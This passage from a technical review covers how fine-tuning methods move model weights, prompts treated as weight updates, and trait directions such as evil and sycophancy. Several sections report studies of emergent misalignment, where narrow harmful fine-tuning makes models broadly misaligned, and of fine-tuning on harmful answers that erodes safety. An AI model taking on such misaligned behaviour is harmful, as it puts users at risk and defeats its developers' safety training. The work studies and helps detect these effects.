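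Output directions are therefore a fairer basis for comparing LoRA runs than the full cosine. By that measure, SFT, RFT and RIFT agree with each other at 0.97 to 0.98, while offline GRPO agrees with them at about 0.79 and DPO at 0.11. The input directions of DPO and SFT agree at 0.66 to 0.70, although the shared $A$ may account for some of that. The seed can't explain DPO's difference, because changing the seed greatly alters the input directions but not the output directions.

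The learning rate and the data might explain the low cosine. DPO used a learning rate ten times smaller than the other offline methods because a higher one made training diverge. For SFT, a tenfold change in the learning rate was enough to lower the cosine to about 0.55. DPO also trained on about 1,800 pairs, while the others trained on about 75,000 solutions. At 32 examples per step, 1,000 steps would take DPO through its pairs about 18 times, while SFT would see less than half of its solutions once. The cosine of 0.06 reflects all of these differences together.

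### The reported barrier around DPO

Nikolich and colleagues also report a sharp barrier between RIFT and DPO. RIFT's loss is 2.25, and they give losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64 in the DPO half of the line between the two models. The last of these is the loss of the DPO model itself. The reported losses rise towards DPO's loss and never exceed it, so they show no barrier under a definition that subtracts the loss of the worse endpoint.

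A barrier is usually measured by subtracting the weighted average of the losses at the two ends from the loss at each point along the path. If the three losses come from points halfway, three quarters of the way and all the way to DPO, the weighted averages are 5.45, 7.04 and 8.64, and the largest excess is 0.02. The middle loss would indicate a substantial barrier only if it came from a mixture with clearly less than 75% DPO. At 60%, for example, the excess would be 0.98. The three losses alone therefore don't establish that a barrier exists.

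The choice of loss is also a problem, because it measures the probability the model gives to the correct final answer immediately after the question, without any working. DPO's model tends to write long solutions and check them before it answers, so it scores badly even though it solves more problems than RIFT's. Nikolich and colleagues acknowledge this bias but still conclude that interpolation destroys the solution. Accuracy along the interpolation line would be a better test.

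DPO's update is also about 13 times shorter than those of the SFT group, so the line from RIFT to DPO ends near the starting checkpoint. Much of the rise in loss along this line could therefore come from undoing RIFT's training. Measuring the loss on the line from RIFT to the starting checkpoint would show how much of the rise is due to DPO.

Internal representations give better evidence that the DPO model differs from some of the others. Nikolich and colleagues compared the activations of pairs of models using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that reaches 1 when two sets of activations match up to rotation and scale. The SFT and RIFT pair scored above 0.99 in every layer. The offline GRPO and DPO pair scored near 0.93 in the first layers but fell to about 0.45 in the last third of the network. DPO moved the weights very little, so it may be offline GRPO that moved away from the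 original representations.

### Evolution strategies and GRPO

Hoy, Wang and Pan, in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared two methods that do reach about the same accuracy on the training task. One is GRPO. The other is evolution strategies, a gradient-free search that makes $N$ copies of the model at each step, adds random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies on the task. It then moves the model towards the noise that scored well:

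$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\epsilon_i$ is the unscaled noise in copy $i$, and $Z_i$ is that copy's score in standard deviations from the average. The team trained all the weights of Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn, with 200 examples of each. The tasks were an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, mathematics, chemistry, and yes-or-no reading questions.

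| Measure | Before training | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, after Countdown | 20.5% | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Norm of the update, after Countdown | – | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Entries that changed by 0.00001 or less, after Countdown | – | 3.8% | 88.0% |
| Stable rank, after Countdown | – | 1,100 | 60 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), after all four tasks | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
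| Instruction following (IFEval), after all four tasks | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

After training on Countdown, the cosine similarity between the two weight updates was 0.0001. The model trained with evolution strategies lost general knowledge, while the one trained with GRPO did slightly worse at following instructions. Hoy and colleagues also measured how much each stage of training changed the model's outputs on the other tasks, relative to the change on the task being trained. The average ratio was 0.53 for evolution strategies and 0.23 for GRPO, but this difference is uncertain because the ratio for evolution strategies had a standard deviation of 0.41 across the three seeds.

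Their explanation is that evolution strategies mostly take a random walk. Some directions in weight space have no effect on the score. In those directions, each $Z_i$ is unrelated to the noise it multiplies, so every step adds pure noise with a variance of $\alpha^2/N$ per weight. After $T$ steps on $d$ weights, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2 T d}{N}.$$

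Gradient descent wouldn't move in those directions at all. With the experiment's settings ($\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$, 100 steps per task and 4.02 billion weights), the formula predicts distances of 86.8, 122.8, 150.4 and 173.7 after each of the four tasks. The measured distances were 87.3, 122.8, 150.0 and 173.0. Because nothing in the formula was fitted to the data, this close match is strong evidence that almost all of the movement is random.

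The random walk may also explain the lost knowledge. A distance of 87 over four billion weights is equivalent to adding noise of about 0.0014 to each weight, and a distance of 173 to about 0.0027. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to a different Qwen model, its maths and general knowledge scores held steady with noise up to 0.0015, but its coding score had begun to fall when the noise reached 0.003. Evolution strategies seem to have changed the weights of the four-billion-weight model by amounts in a similar range.

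It is less clear that the two methods learned the same thing apart from the noise. Hoy and colleagues propose that both updates contain a similar task-relevant part, to which evolution strategies add a large random part. In the simplest version, the evolution strategies update would contain GRPO's whole update, and the cosine between the two would be the ratio of their lengths, $1/87$, or about 0.011. The measured cosine, 0.0001, is about a hundred times smaller. Evolution strategies moved the model only $87.28 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.009$ along GRPO's direction, less than 1% as far as GRPO did.

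The shortfall has two possible explanations. Most of GRPO's update may be irrelevant to the task, since its optimiser, a variant of Adam, can move weights that have very small gradients. Or the two methods may have solved the task by changing different things. Hoy and colleagues predict a cosine of about 0.00016, close to the measured value, but only by assuming that around 100 directions matter and ignoring the constants that set the lengths of the updates. They leave a more principled estimate of the number of directions to future work.

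Interpolation can't distinguish between these explanations. The team tested mixtures with 25%, 50% and 75% of GRPO's weights and found no significant drop in accuracy. But the evolution-strategies update is 87 times as long as the GRPO update, so the line from the evolution-strategies model to the GRPO model is less than one degree away from the line back to the starting checkpoint. The test therefore mostly shows what happens as the long update shrinks and the short one grows. As with the emergently misaligned models, the halfway mixture could also do well merely because both models tend to give the same answers.

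### Updates from different tasks and stages

Low cosines between updates for different tasks might be useful, because perpendicular updates may interfere less when a developer combines them. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) separately trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, science, coding and logic, using SFT and GRPO. The average norm of the updates was 7.4 for SFT and 0.03 for GRPO. Cosines between SFT updates for different tasks ranged in size from about 0.1 to almost 1, and some were negative. Cosines between GRPO updates averaged around 0.00001, no more than expected by chance.

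The models' behaviour also differed. SFT on one task raised accuracy on that task by 4.0 percentage points on average and lowered it on the others by 5.1. GRPO raised accuracy by 6.8 points on the trained task and by 2.3 points on the others.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the way GRPO scores answers. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer $k$ receives an advantage $\hat A_k$, its reward relative to the group average. Let $S_k$ be the gradient that would make answer $k$ more likely, and $\bar S$ the average of these gradients over the group. Because the advantages sum to zero,

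$$\sum_k \hat A_k S_k = \sum_k \hat A_k\,(S_k - \bar S).$$

Anything the answers in a group have in common, such as their format, cancels out of the gradient. The expected inner product between the gradients of two tasks is then at most $V_iV_j$ in size, where $V_i$ measures how much the answers' gradients vary within a group for task $i$. For SFT, the limit is $M_iM_j$, where $M_i$ measures the full size of the gradients.

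This limit explains the small inner product but not the small cosine. For example, two gradients of length 0.01 that point in the same direction have an inner product of only 0.0001 but a cosine of 1. To explain the low cosine, Zhu and colleagues add that independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. This explanation assumes that what a model learns from two tasks under GRPO is unrelated, which is the point in question.

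The training data could explain some of the difference more simply. SFT trained on reasoning written by other models, while GRPO trained on the model's own answers. For mathematics and coding, the two methods also used different datasets, and SFT's learning rate was about three times higher. All four SFT runs had to learn to imitate an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which could give their updates a common direction whatever the task. A shared format could also explain some of the overlap between the updates of emergently misaligned models.

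Zhu and colleagues trained all of a model's weights separately on each of four tasks, then added the four updates together. The combined GRPO model kept 94% of the accuracy of the single-task models, while the combined SFT model kept 65%. The 94% overstates how much of the improvement remained, because it includes accuracy that the original model already had. Single-task GRPO improved accuracy by 9.3 points on average, and the combined model kept 6.6 of them, or 71%. When they used a model with seven billion weights, the combined GRPO model kept 3.3 of 6.5 points, or 51%. Both combined SFT models were less accurate than the original models.

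The GRPO merge may have succeeded because the updates were short, rather than because of the angles between them. The tangent approximation is more accurate for short updates, and where it holds, their effects on the raw outputs add up. Shrinking the SFT updates to the length of the GRPO updates before adding them would help separate the two explanations, though it would also weaken what SFT had learned.

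When a model is trained in stages, its cumulative updates can have high cosines with each other even if the changes made in each stage are unrelated, because each cumulative update includes the changes from earlier stages. For example, if three stages each add a mutually perpendicular update of the same length, the cumulative update after the second stage has a cosine of 0.71 with the one after the first and 0.82 with the one after the third. *ACLArena* (2026) found this effect in an eight-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on four domains in turn. The cumulative updates had high cosines, but the cosines between the changes made in separate stages were at most 0.004 in absolute value.

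In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) examined reinforcement learning that follows SFT, the usual order when developers use both. They compared the parts of the two updates that remix each matrix's existing input and output directions, and calculated a chance level for matrices of those shapes. Of 12 comparisons, six had cosines significantly below zero, three had cosines significantly above zero, and three were indistinguishable from chance. Reinforcement learning therefore sometimes reverses a little of what SFT did. The reinforcement-learning updates were only 0.4% to 17% as long as the total change.

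The weight updates from SFT and reinforcement-learning runs that started independently from the same base model were more closely aligned. In one pair with matched data and computation, the two updates were nearly identical in direction and length. One pair is too few to establish a pattern, but it shows that SFT and reinforcement learning don't always move the weights in perpendicular directions. Qi and colleagues conclude that the name of the algorithm matters less than the data and the amount of training.

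### Whether shared directions mean shared behaviour

A cosine weights each part of an update by its size, regardless of its effect on behaviour. Qi and colleagues tested this effect by removing the part of each update that only strengthens or weakens a matrix's existing connections. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had clearly improved maths performance, the model stayed within 4.3 percentage points of its full score. In the other case, a small model trained to imitate a much larger one lost 20.3 points. In one of the 24 cases, removing that part lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of the same length lowered it by 15.2. Two updates could therefore have a high cosine because they share a large component that barely affects behaviour, or a low cosine even though they share a small component that affects it strongly.

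A direction that matters may still not be specific to one behaviour. Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that the weights contain a safety subspace, a set of directions responsible for a model's safe behaviour. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the strongest directions of the update that had made each model safe, then fine-tuned the safe model on either maths problems or harmful answers. If those directions were specific to safety, the update from harmful answers should depend on them more than the update from maths problems.

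Both updates had about the same share of their squared length in the supposed safety subspace. Keeping only the part of an update in that subspace preserved more of the maths improvement than keeping an equal share in random directions, but it also preserved more of the harmfulness. When Ponkshe and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the maths data and removed the safety directions from the resulting update, maths ability and harmfulness fell together. They conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions.

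They also compared the subspaces of the updates, scoring overlap as the average squared cosine of the principal angles. For random subspaces with $k_P$ and $k_Q$ directions in $d$ dimensions, this score averages $\max(k_P,k_Q)/d$. All the pairs overlapped more than this, but the maths update overlapped more with the harmful update than the harmful update did with the original safety training. An overlap above chance therefore doesn't show that two updates change the same behaviour. An update from an unrelated task is a more informative baseline than random subspaces, and studies of shared updates could include one with little extra work.

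The overlap score ignores sign. An update and its exact opposite occupy the same subspace and score 1, although one could make a model safer and the other less safe. The finding also concerns directions taken from safety training. A particular update can still damage safety selectively, as Chen and colleagues found with harmful examples from AdvBench, even if it can't be identified in advance from those directions. The paper's earlier title, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, was broader, and the added "Linearly" describes the evidence more accurately.

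## Prompts treated as temporary weight changes

For any single token, a prompt has exactly the same effect as a small change to the model's weights, but the change differs from token to token. Researchers can approximate a prompt with one fixed weight change, which often scores almost as well as the prompt. The evidence that such changes resemble what gradient descent would produce comes mainly from small models trained on toy regression problems.

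### The rank-one identity

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small feedforward network, the MLP, then processes each token separately. Within a layer, a prompt can therefore affect the MLP only by changing its input.

Let $W$ be the MLP's first weight matrix, $a$ its input without the prompt and $a + \delta$ its input with the prompt. The weight change that replaces the prompt must satisfy

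$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + \delta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W\,a = W\delta.$$

One solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

because $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$. This is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that it is the smallest change that satisfies the equation, and that it has no effect on inputs perpendicular to $a$.

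Suppose the two-weight model has weights $(1,2)$, and a prompt adds $\delta = (0,1)$ to every input. On the input $(1,0)$, the prompt raises the output from 1 to 3. The formula gives $\Delta W = (2,0)$, and the new weights, $(3,2)$, also output 3. But on the input $(0,1)$, the prompted model outputs 4, while the new weights output 2, the same as the original model without the prompt. On $(2,0)$, the prompted model outputs 4 and the new weights output 6. The weight change that is exact for the first input is wrong for the other two, even though the prompt adds 2 to the output for all three. Adding a constant 2 to the output would work for every input here, but in a real model $\delta$ also varies between tokens, so a constant isn't exact either.

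In a full transformer, the residual stream carries $\delta$ past the MLP as well as through it, so the exact replacement also needs a constant added at each layer. Dherin and colleagues calculated these changes for a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, and the modified model's layer outputs matched those of the prompted model to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the designs of Gemma and Llama, two families of open language models, but notes that this doesn't immediately provide a single update that works for every query. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) measured the cosine similarities between these token-by-token updates. The updates for different positions were related in much the same way in every layer, but the last token's updates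 in different layers showed no consistent relation.

Dherin and colleagues discuss an earlier proof that context cannot be converted exactly into the weights of standard attention. The identity is compatible with that proof because it changes the MLP weights instead and must be recalculated for each token.

The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it alone is not evidence that a model learns anything from a prompt.

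### When attention performs gradient descent

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The argument that it works like gradient descent is clearest for linear attention, a simplified form of attention. Each example $i$ in the prompt supplies a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and a query $q$ receives

$$\sum_i (k_i^\top q)\,v_i = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q.$$

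The matrix in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so here the prompt acts as one fixed weight matrix. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) points out that this matrix is the result of one gradient step of size 1 from $W = 0$ on the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i \lVert v_i - Wk_i\rVert^2$.

Suppose the prompt contains two examples of doubling, $1 \to 2$ and $2 \to 4$, and the query is 3. A model with one weight, starting at 0, has a gradient of $-(1\times2 + 2\times4) = -10$. A step of size 0.2 brings the weight to 2, so the model predicts 6. Linear attention that uses the inputs as keys and the outputs as values computes $(1\times3)\times2 + (2\times3)\times4 = 30$, and scaling by the same 0.2 also gives 6.

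The equivalence doesn't hold for ordinary attention, which takes the exponential of each match between key and query and then divides by the total. Each example's contribution therefore has to be recalculated for every query, so no single matrix describes the whole prompt.

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues found that transformers trained on regression problems approximate gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes this and two related results. Akyürek and colleagues showed that such models can also imitate ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Ahn and colleagues proved that the optimal transformer in their setting performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which takes larger steps in some directions than in others. They also proved that further layers can perform further steps. Dai and colleagues extended the claim to language. Their mathematics also assumed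 linear attention, but they experimented on large GPT models and concluded that in-context learning is a form of implicit fine-tuning.

The main later critiques, *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) and *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), argue that the resemblance weakens in real language models. One reason for doubt is that a gradient step changes early layers according to an error measured at the output, whereas a model reading a prompt computes its early layers before there is any output.

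Experiments with wrong labels give another reason to doubt that models run gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. Min and colleagues found that replacing the examples' labels with random ones barely hurt performance, whereas a model that ran gradient descent on those labels should have learned a random task. But Wei and colleagues later found that larger models do learn from switched labels, so the random-label result may not apply to them. Dherin and colleagues, who describe both studies, also cite the view that examples mostly help a model retrieve skills it learned in pretraining.

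### The implicit update compared with real gradient steps

Dherin and colleagues compared the rank-one update with actual fine-tuning, but only on regression with a single-layer transformer. Each problem had a random linear rule with two input features, and the prompt gave examples of the rule followed by a query. The team calculated the implicit update to the MLP matrix for each number of examples in the prompt. They then started from the same trained weights and fine-tuned that matrix on the same examples, one at a time, with a tuned learning rate.

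The error on the query fell in a similar way for both. The paper plots the cosine between the two kinds of update and calls them "highly aligned", but gives no value. This alignment is better evidence than the gradient-descent formula the team also derived, because they acknowledge that any series of weight changes can be written as gradient steps on some artificial loss. Some of the alignment could still come from the MLP's inputs. Both kinds of update are built from those inputs, so anything the inputs have in common raises the cosine, whatever the rule.

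The result also comes from a network trained only to learn regression rules from prompts. It shows that reading examples and training on them can change a matrix in similar directions, but a language model trained on ordinary text may handle examples differently.

### Turning a prompt into a reusable edit

To replace a prompt for good, a developer needs one change that works for many tokens. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, run the model with and without an instruction on a set of example texts. For each token $i$, they record the input $a_i$ without the instruction and the shift $\delta_i$ that the instruction causes. The best constant is the average of the $\delta_i$, which is the same kind of average that researchers use to extract trait directions from contrasting prompts. The best matrix, by least squares, is

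$$\Delta W = \Big(\sum_i W\delta_i\,a_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

In the two-weight example, fitting the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ gives $\Delta W = (2,2)$, which matches the prompted model's outputs exactly on both. On the new input $(1,1)$, the patched model outputs 7 and the prompted model outputs 5. In general, a matrix whose inputs have $n$ dimensions can fit any $n$ linearly independent inputs perfectly, whatever the prompted model outputs for them, so only performance on new inputs shows whether the patch has captured the prompt.

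Dherin and colleagues had tried this on regression and found that the gap between fitted and new queries narrowed as they fitted more queries, up to 100. This was an easy test because each query was only two numbers. Mazzawi and colleagues moved to a language model, Gemma 3 with one billion weights, and patched every layer in turn.

| Task | With the instruction, original model | Without it, patched model |
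|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Invented dictionary, 4 entries | 100% | 100% |
| Invented dictionary, 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

The patch also lowered the toxicity of rewritten comments to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the instruction, but its rewrites were less similar in meaning to the reference versions (62.2 against 68.1). Accuracy on the invented dictionaries fell considerably when the questions had a different format from the fitted ones. The patch had evidently captured part of the format along with the facts. *PatchKV* (2026) uses a similar least-squares method to restore information that a model loses when it compresses its record of a long context.

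A single vector can hold even less of a prompt than a matrix. A task vector is the model's activation at the last token of a prompt full of examples, which researchers can insert into a prompt that has none. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that the inserted vector acts like a single example blended from those in the original prompt. In a linear-attention model, one example yields a rank-one matrix, which can't represent most two-way mappings. All its outputs are multiples of one vector, so if it maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, then $y$ must be a multiple of $x$, and only $x$ and $-x$ work in both directions.

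They tested this on Llama-7B by combining tasks with their inverses. The vector changed lower case to upper with 91% accuracy and upper to lower with 99%, but reached only 55% when the model had to switch whichever case it was given. With examples in the prompt instead, the model scored 100% on all three. Antonyms, which resemble the $-x$ case, were an exception, and there the vector scored 73% and the prompt 83%. The results fit the theory, but the vector may also fail because it comes from a prompt with one particular query, and so already encodes the direction that query needed.

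### Training a model to imitate its prompted self

Context distillation uses ordinary training to build a prompt into the weights. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees the prompt $c$ and the question $x$. The student starts from the same weights but sees only the question, and training pulls its predictions towards the teacher's:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\,\Big\Vert\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

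Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the weights of the teacher and the student, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A simpler version fine-tunes the student on answers the prompted teacher generates.

The loss only compares outputs on the training questions. If a prompted teacher outputs 1 on the input $(1,1)$, routes P and Q in the two-weight model both match that output exactly but disagree on other inputs. Successful distillation therefore shows that the weights can produce the prompted behaviour, but not that they produce it in the same way as the prompt.

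Ordinary fine-tuning on a prompt's text is a poor substitute for giving the model the prompt. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) tried to improve on this with meta-training, which adjusts a model's starting weights so that it learns better from later training. For each passage, they took one gradient step on it, asked the resulting model a question without showing it the passage, and compared its answer with that of a model that could read the passage. They then changed the starting weights to bring the two answers closer.

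They used a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights. SQuAD tests questions about a passage, and WikiText tests the continuation of one.

| Method | SQuAD accuracy | WikiText accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 87.7% | 43.0% |
| One gradient step, without meta-training | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| One gradient step, after meta-training all the weights | 58.6% | 37.2% |
| One gradient step on a meta-trained LoRA adapter | 72.0% | 38.3% |

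These figures come from meta-training on correct answers, but training on the prompted model's own answers gave almost the same results. Meta-training all the weights recovered 28% of the gap on SQuAD, and the LoRA version recovered 61%.

The improvement was specific to the kind of text used in meta-training. A model meta-trained on WikiText and then fine-tuned on SQuAD scored 47.8%, no better than without meta-training. The improvement also disappeared when the model was updated on several passages at once. After a step on 16 passages, the model meta-trained on single passages scored 39.6%, compared with 42.6% for the model without meta-training. Zhang and colleagues had limited computing power and expect broader meta-training to generalise better. The results so far suggest that a gradient step can imitate a prompt after meta-training, but doesn't naturally do so in a small language model.

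### Direct edits, fine-tuning and distillation on the same examples

Skianis and Likas (2026) compared most of these routes on one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They used six tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and adding 7, with 16 examples of each. They also gave the examples to four much stronger language models, called editors, which could inspect and overwrite the small model's weights but could not use gradients. Every version except the prompted model then had to do the task with no examples in its prompt.

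| Method | Mean accuracy | Weights changed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no examples | 0.3% | none |
| Original model, 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% | none |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.5% | 494 million |
| Context distillation | 88.0% | 494 million |
| LoRA | 87.9% | 22 million |
| Rank-one fine-tuning of one matrix | 88.2% | 4.4 million |
| Edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 8,512 |
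| Edit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4.4 million |
| Edit by Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 374,080 |
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 545,664 |
| Average of the implicit rank-one updates | 12.8% | 8.7 million |

The editors' scores cover only the runs they finished. Counting every run lowers Opus 5.5 to 80.5% and Gemini to 87.6%. The editors also added examples from their own knowledge. When Skianis and Likas restricted them to the 16 examples provided, Gemini scored 85.8% and Astra 81.0%, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for the gradient-based methods.

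The failure of the implicit update is weak evidence against the identity, because the test changed a single layer, left out the constants that the exact version needs, and averaged the updates for 16 queries. Averaging can greatly weaken the updates. In the two-weight example, the exact updates for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Their average, $(1,1)$, has half the required effect on each query. Skianis and Likas acknowledge that a better implementation might work better.

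The edited models gave the same answer as the prompted model on 83% to 85% of test items, and the fine-tuned models on 81% to 83%. High accuracy alone could produce most of this agreement. Two models that are right 89% and 88% of the time would both be right on about 78% of items if their errors were unrelated. When the prompted model was wrong, the fine-tuned models gave the same wrong answer only 13% to 18% of the time, and the edited models 12% to 20%.

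The team also measured how each method shifted the activations at the last token of the prompt. After the final layer, the cosine similarity between this shift and the one caused by the examples was 0.72 to 0.82 for the gradient-based methods and 0.67 to 0.87 for the editors. Some of this similarity must come from learning the answer format, since the original model usually just copied the input.

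The routes differed much more when the format changed. On five wordings not used in training, LoRA scored 29.8%, full fine-tuning 24.7% and context distillation 20.5%, while the prompted model scored 79.9%. The comparison favours the prompted model, because its examples used each new wording and the trained models had seen only the old one. Even so, routes that were almost equal on the original test did not give the model the same general ability.

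The editors' changes help explain this. In 89 of 138 runs, the editor mainly measured the activation shift that the examples caused and wrote it into the weights, often in MLP units that responded to the exact format of the prompt. But an edit could also succeed without imitating the prompt. On Llama-3.2-1B, Gemini's edits for doubling numbers and adding 7 both scored 100%, while the prompt scored 83.4% and 80.6%. The activation shifts from these edits had cosines of 0.01 and 0.00 with the prompt's shifts.

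These comparisons all use activations or outputs, so they don't show whether a prompt acts like a weight update similar to the one training produces in a language model. Dherin and colleagues measured that directly, but only for toy regression. One could test this in a language model by fitting a fixed weight patch to a prompt, fine-tuning the same matrices on the same examples, and comparing the cosine similarity between the two updates with the cosine similarity for an unrelated task.

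## Prompt-derived directions compared with the shifts that fine-tuning makes

Prompting a model for a trait and fine-tuning it to have that trait can shift its activations in related directions, but the overlap can be small. Some of the best-known evidence for a match is a correlation across many fine-tuned models, which can occur even if the cosine similarity between the prompt-derived direction and the fine-tuning shift is low in every model.

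### How a prompt yields a trait direction

The usual method comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which extracted directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reruns the method and describes its steps. For each trait, the pipeline generates five instructions that ask for it, five that ask for its opposite, and 40 questions, 20 of which it keeps for testing. Pairing each instruction with each of the other 20 questions gives 100 prompts for the trait and 100 against it. The model answers each prompt ten times, and a judge model scores the 2,000 answers for the trait and for coherence. The pipeline drops answers that are incoherent or don't follow their instruction. The trait direction is the average activation over the remaining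 answers for the trait, minus the average over those against it.

Each layer has its own direction, and researchers usually pick the layer where steering works best. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this was layer 20 for evil and sycophancy, and layer 16 for hallucination. *Persona Vectors in Games* also chose layer 20 for altruism in the same model.

Such directions exist long before a model is trained to chat. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from successive pretraining checkpoints and used them to steer the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Vectors from early in pretraining still changed how strongly the chat model showed each trait. The paper concludes that pretraining creates the persona and later training only adjusts its strength. The steering results are better evidence for pretraining creating the persona than for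 later training only adjusting its strength, because a direction can keep its effect even if later training moves the model mostly in other directions.

### Projecting a shift onto the direction

To compare fine-tuning with a prompt, researchers project the fine-tuning shift $s$ onto the prompt-derived direction $v$:

$$p = \frac{s \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} = \lVert s \rVert \cos(s, v).$$

The projection $p$ is how far fine-tuning moved the average activation along the direction. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that, among models fine-tuned on different datasets, those with a larger projection tended to show more of the trait.

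This is a correlation across models, and we can infer little from it about the cosine for any one model. Suppose three models move 1, 2 and 3 units along $v$, each also moves 10 units in a perpendicular direction, and their trait scores are 20, 40 and 60. The correlation between projection and trait score is perfect, but the cosines are only 0.10, 0.20 and 0.29. In the third model, $v$ accounts for only 8% of the squared length of the shift. Conversely, if three models move 1, 2 and 3 units exactly along $v$ but score 40, 60 and 40, every cosine is 1 and the correlation is zero.

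A strong correlation is still useful, because a developer could use the projection to predict which fine-tuned models have picked up a trait. But if harmful data move a model further in every direction, the projection onto almost any vector will rise with the trait. The correlation for a different trait's vector is therefore a better baseline than zero.

The cosine also depends on the text used to measure the shift. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their originals on ten neutral prompts and ten prompts related to the trained behaviour, a word game called Taboo. The activations moved roughly three to five times as far on the related prompts. For example, if a model shifts by $(4,0)$ on related prompts and by $(0,1)$ on neutral ones, and $v$ is $(1,0)$, then the cosine is 1 on the related prompts, 0 on the neutral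 ones, and 0.97 for an equal mixture.

The choice of tokens also matters, because averaging over a whole prompt can dilute a signal that appears at only a few tokens. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) therefore measures shifts both at the prompt's last token and as an average over all its tokens.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues also steered models along trait directions during fine-tuning to stop them from learning those traits. Such an intervention can test whether a direction affects training, which a correlation or a cosine cannot do.

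### A direction shared by misaligned models

Models that become misaligned after training on different data can have very similar directions. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on narrow sets of harmful or subtly wrong answers. They judged the models' responses to eight open-ended questions and found that every model they tested had become broadly misaligned.

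For a model with 14 billion weights, they subtracted the average activation on aligned responses from the average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activations made it misaligned. To remove the direction from a misaligned model, they subtracted each activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1. This made the model aligned again. Vectors from models trained on different datasets had cosines above 0.8, and a single vector could re-align models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice or extreme sports. Two random directions in this model's 5,120 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.014.

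The result compares fine-tuned models with each other and doesn't use a prompt for evil. Its vectors contrast two sets of responses, not two models reading the same text, so they aren't fine-tuning shifts either. Some of the similarity could come from the responses, since sexist or violent text may produce similar activations in any model. Running the same responses through the original model would show how much. Removing the direction also changes what the models write, which the text alone can't explain, so this is stronger evidence that the models share something that affects their behaviour.

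*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) makes a more direct comparison with prompts, using a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of directions that describes the activations of two models, which helps researchers find how they differ. The dictionary's main misalignment direction had a cosine similarity of 0.171 with a toxic persona direction and 0.175 with a refusal persona direction.

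These were the highest cosines for any direction in the dictionary, and about ten times the typical value for random directions in a space of that size, but each persona accounts for only about 3% of the misalignment direction's squared length. The scores for toxicity and refusal were nearly identical, which gives little reason to think the overlap is specific to toxicity. *Delta-Crosscoder* suggests that its direction represents a broader persona, and cites earlier work in which the best matches approached 0.4.

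### A preference probe that failed on a trained persona

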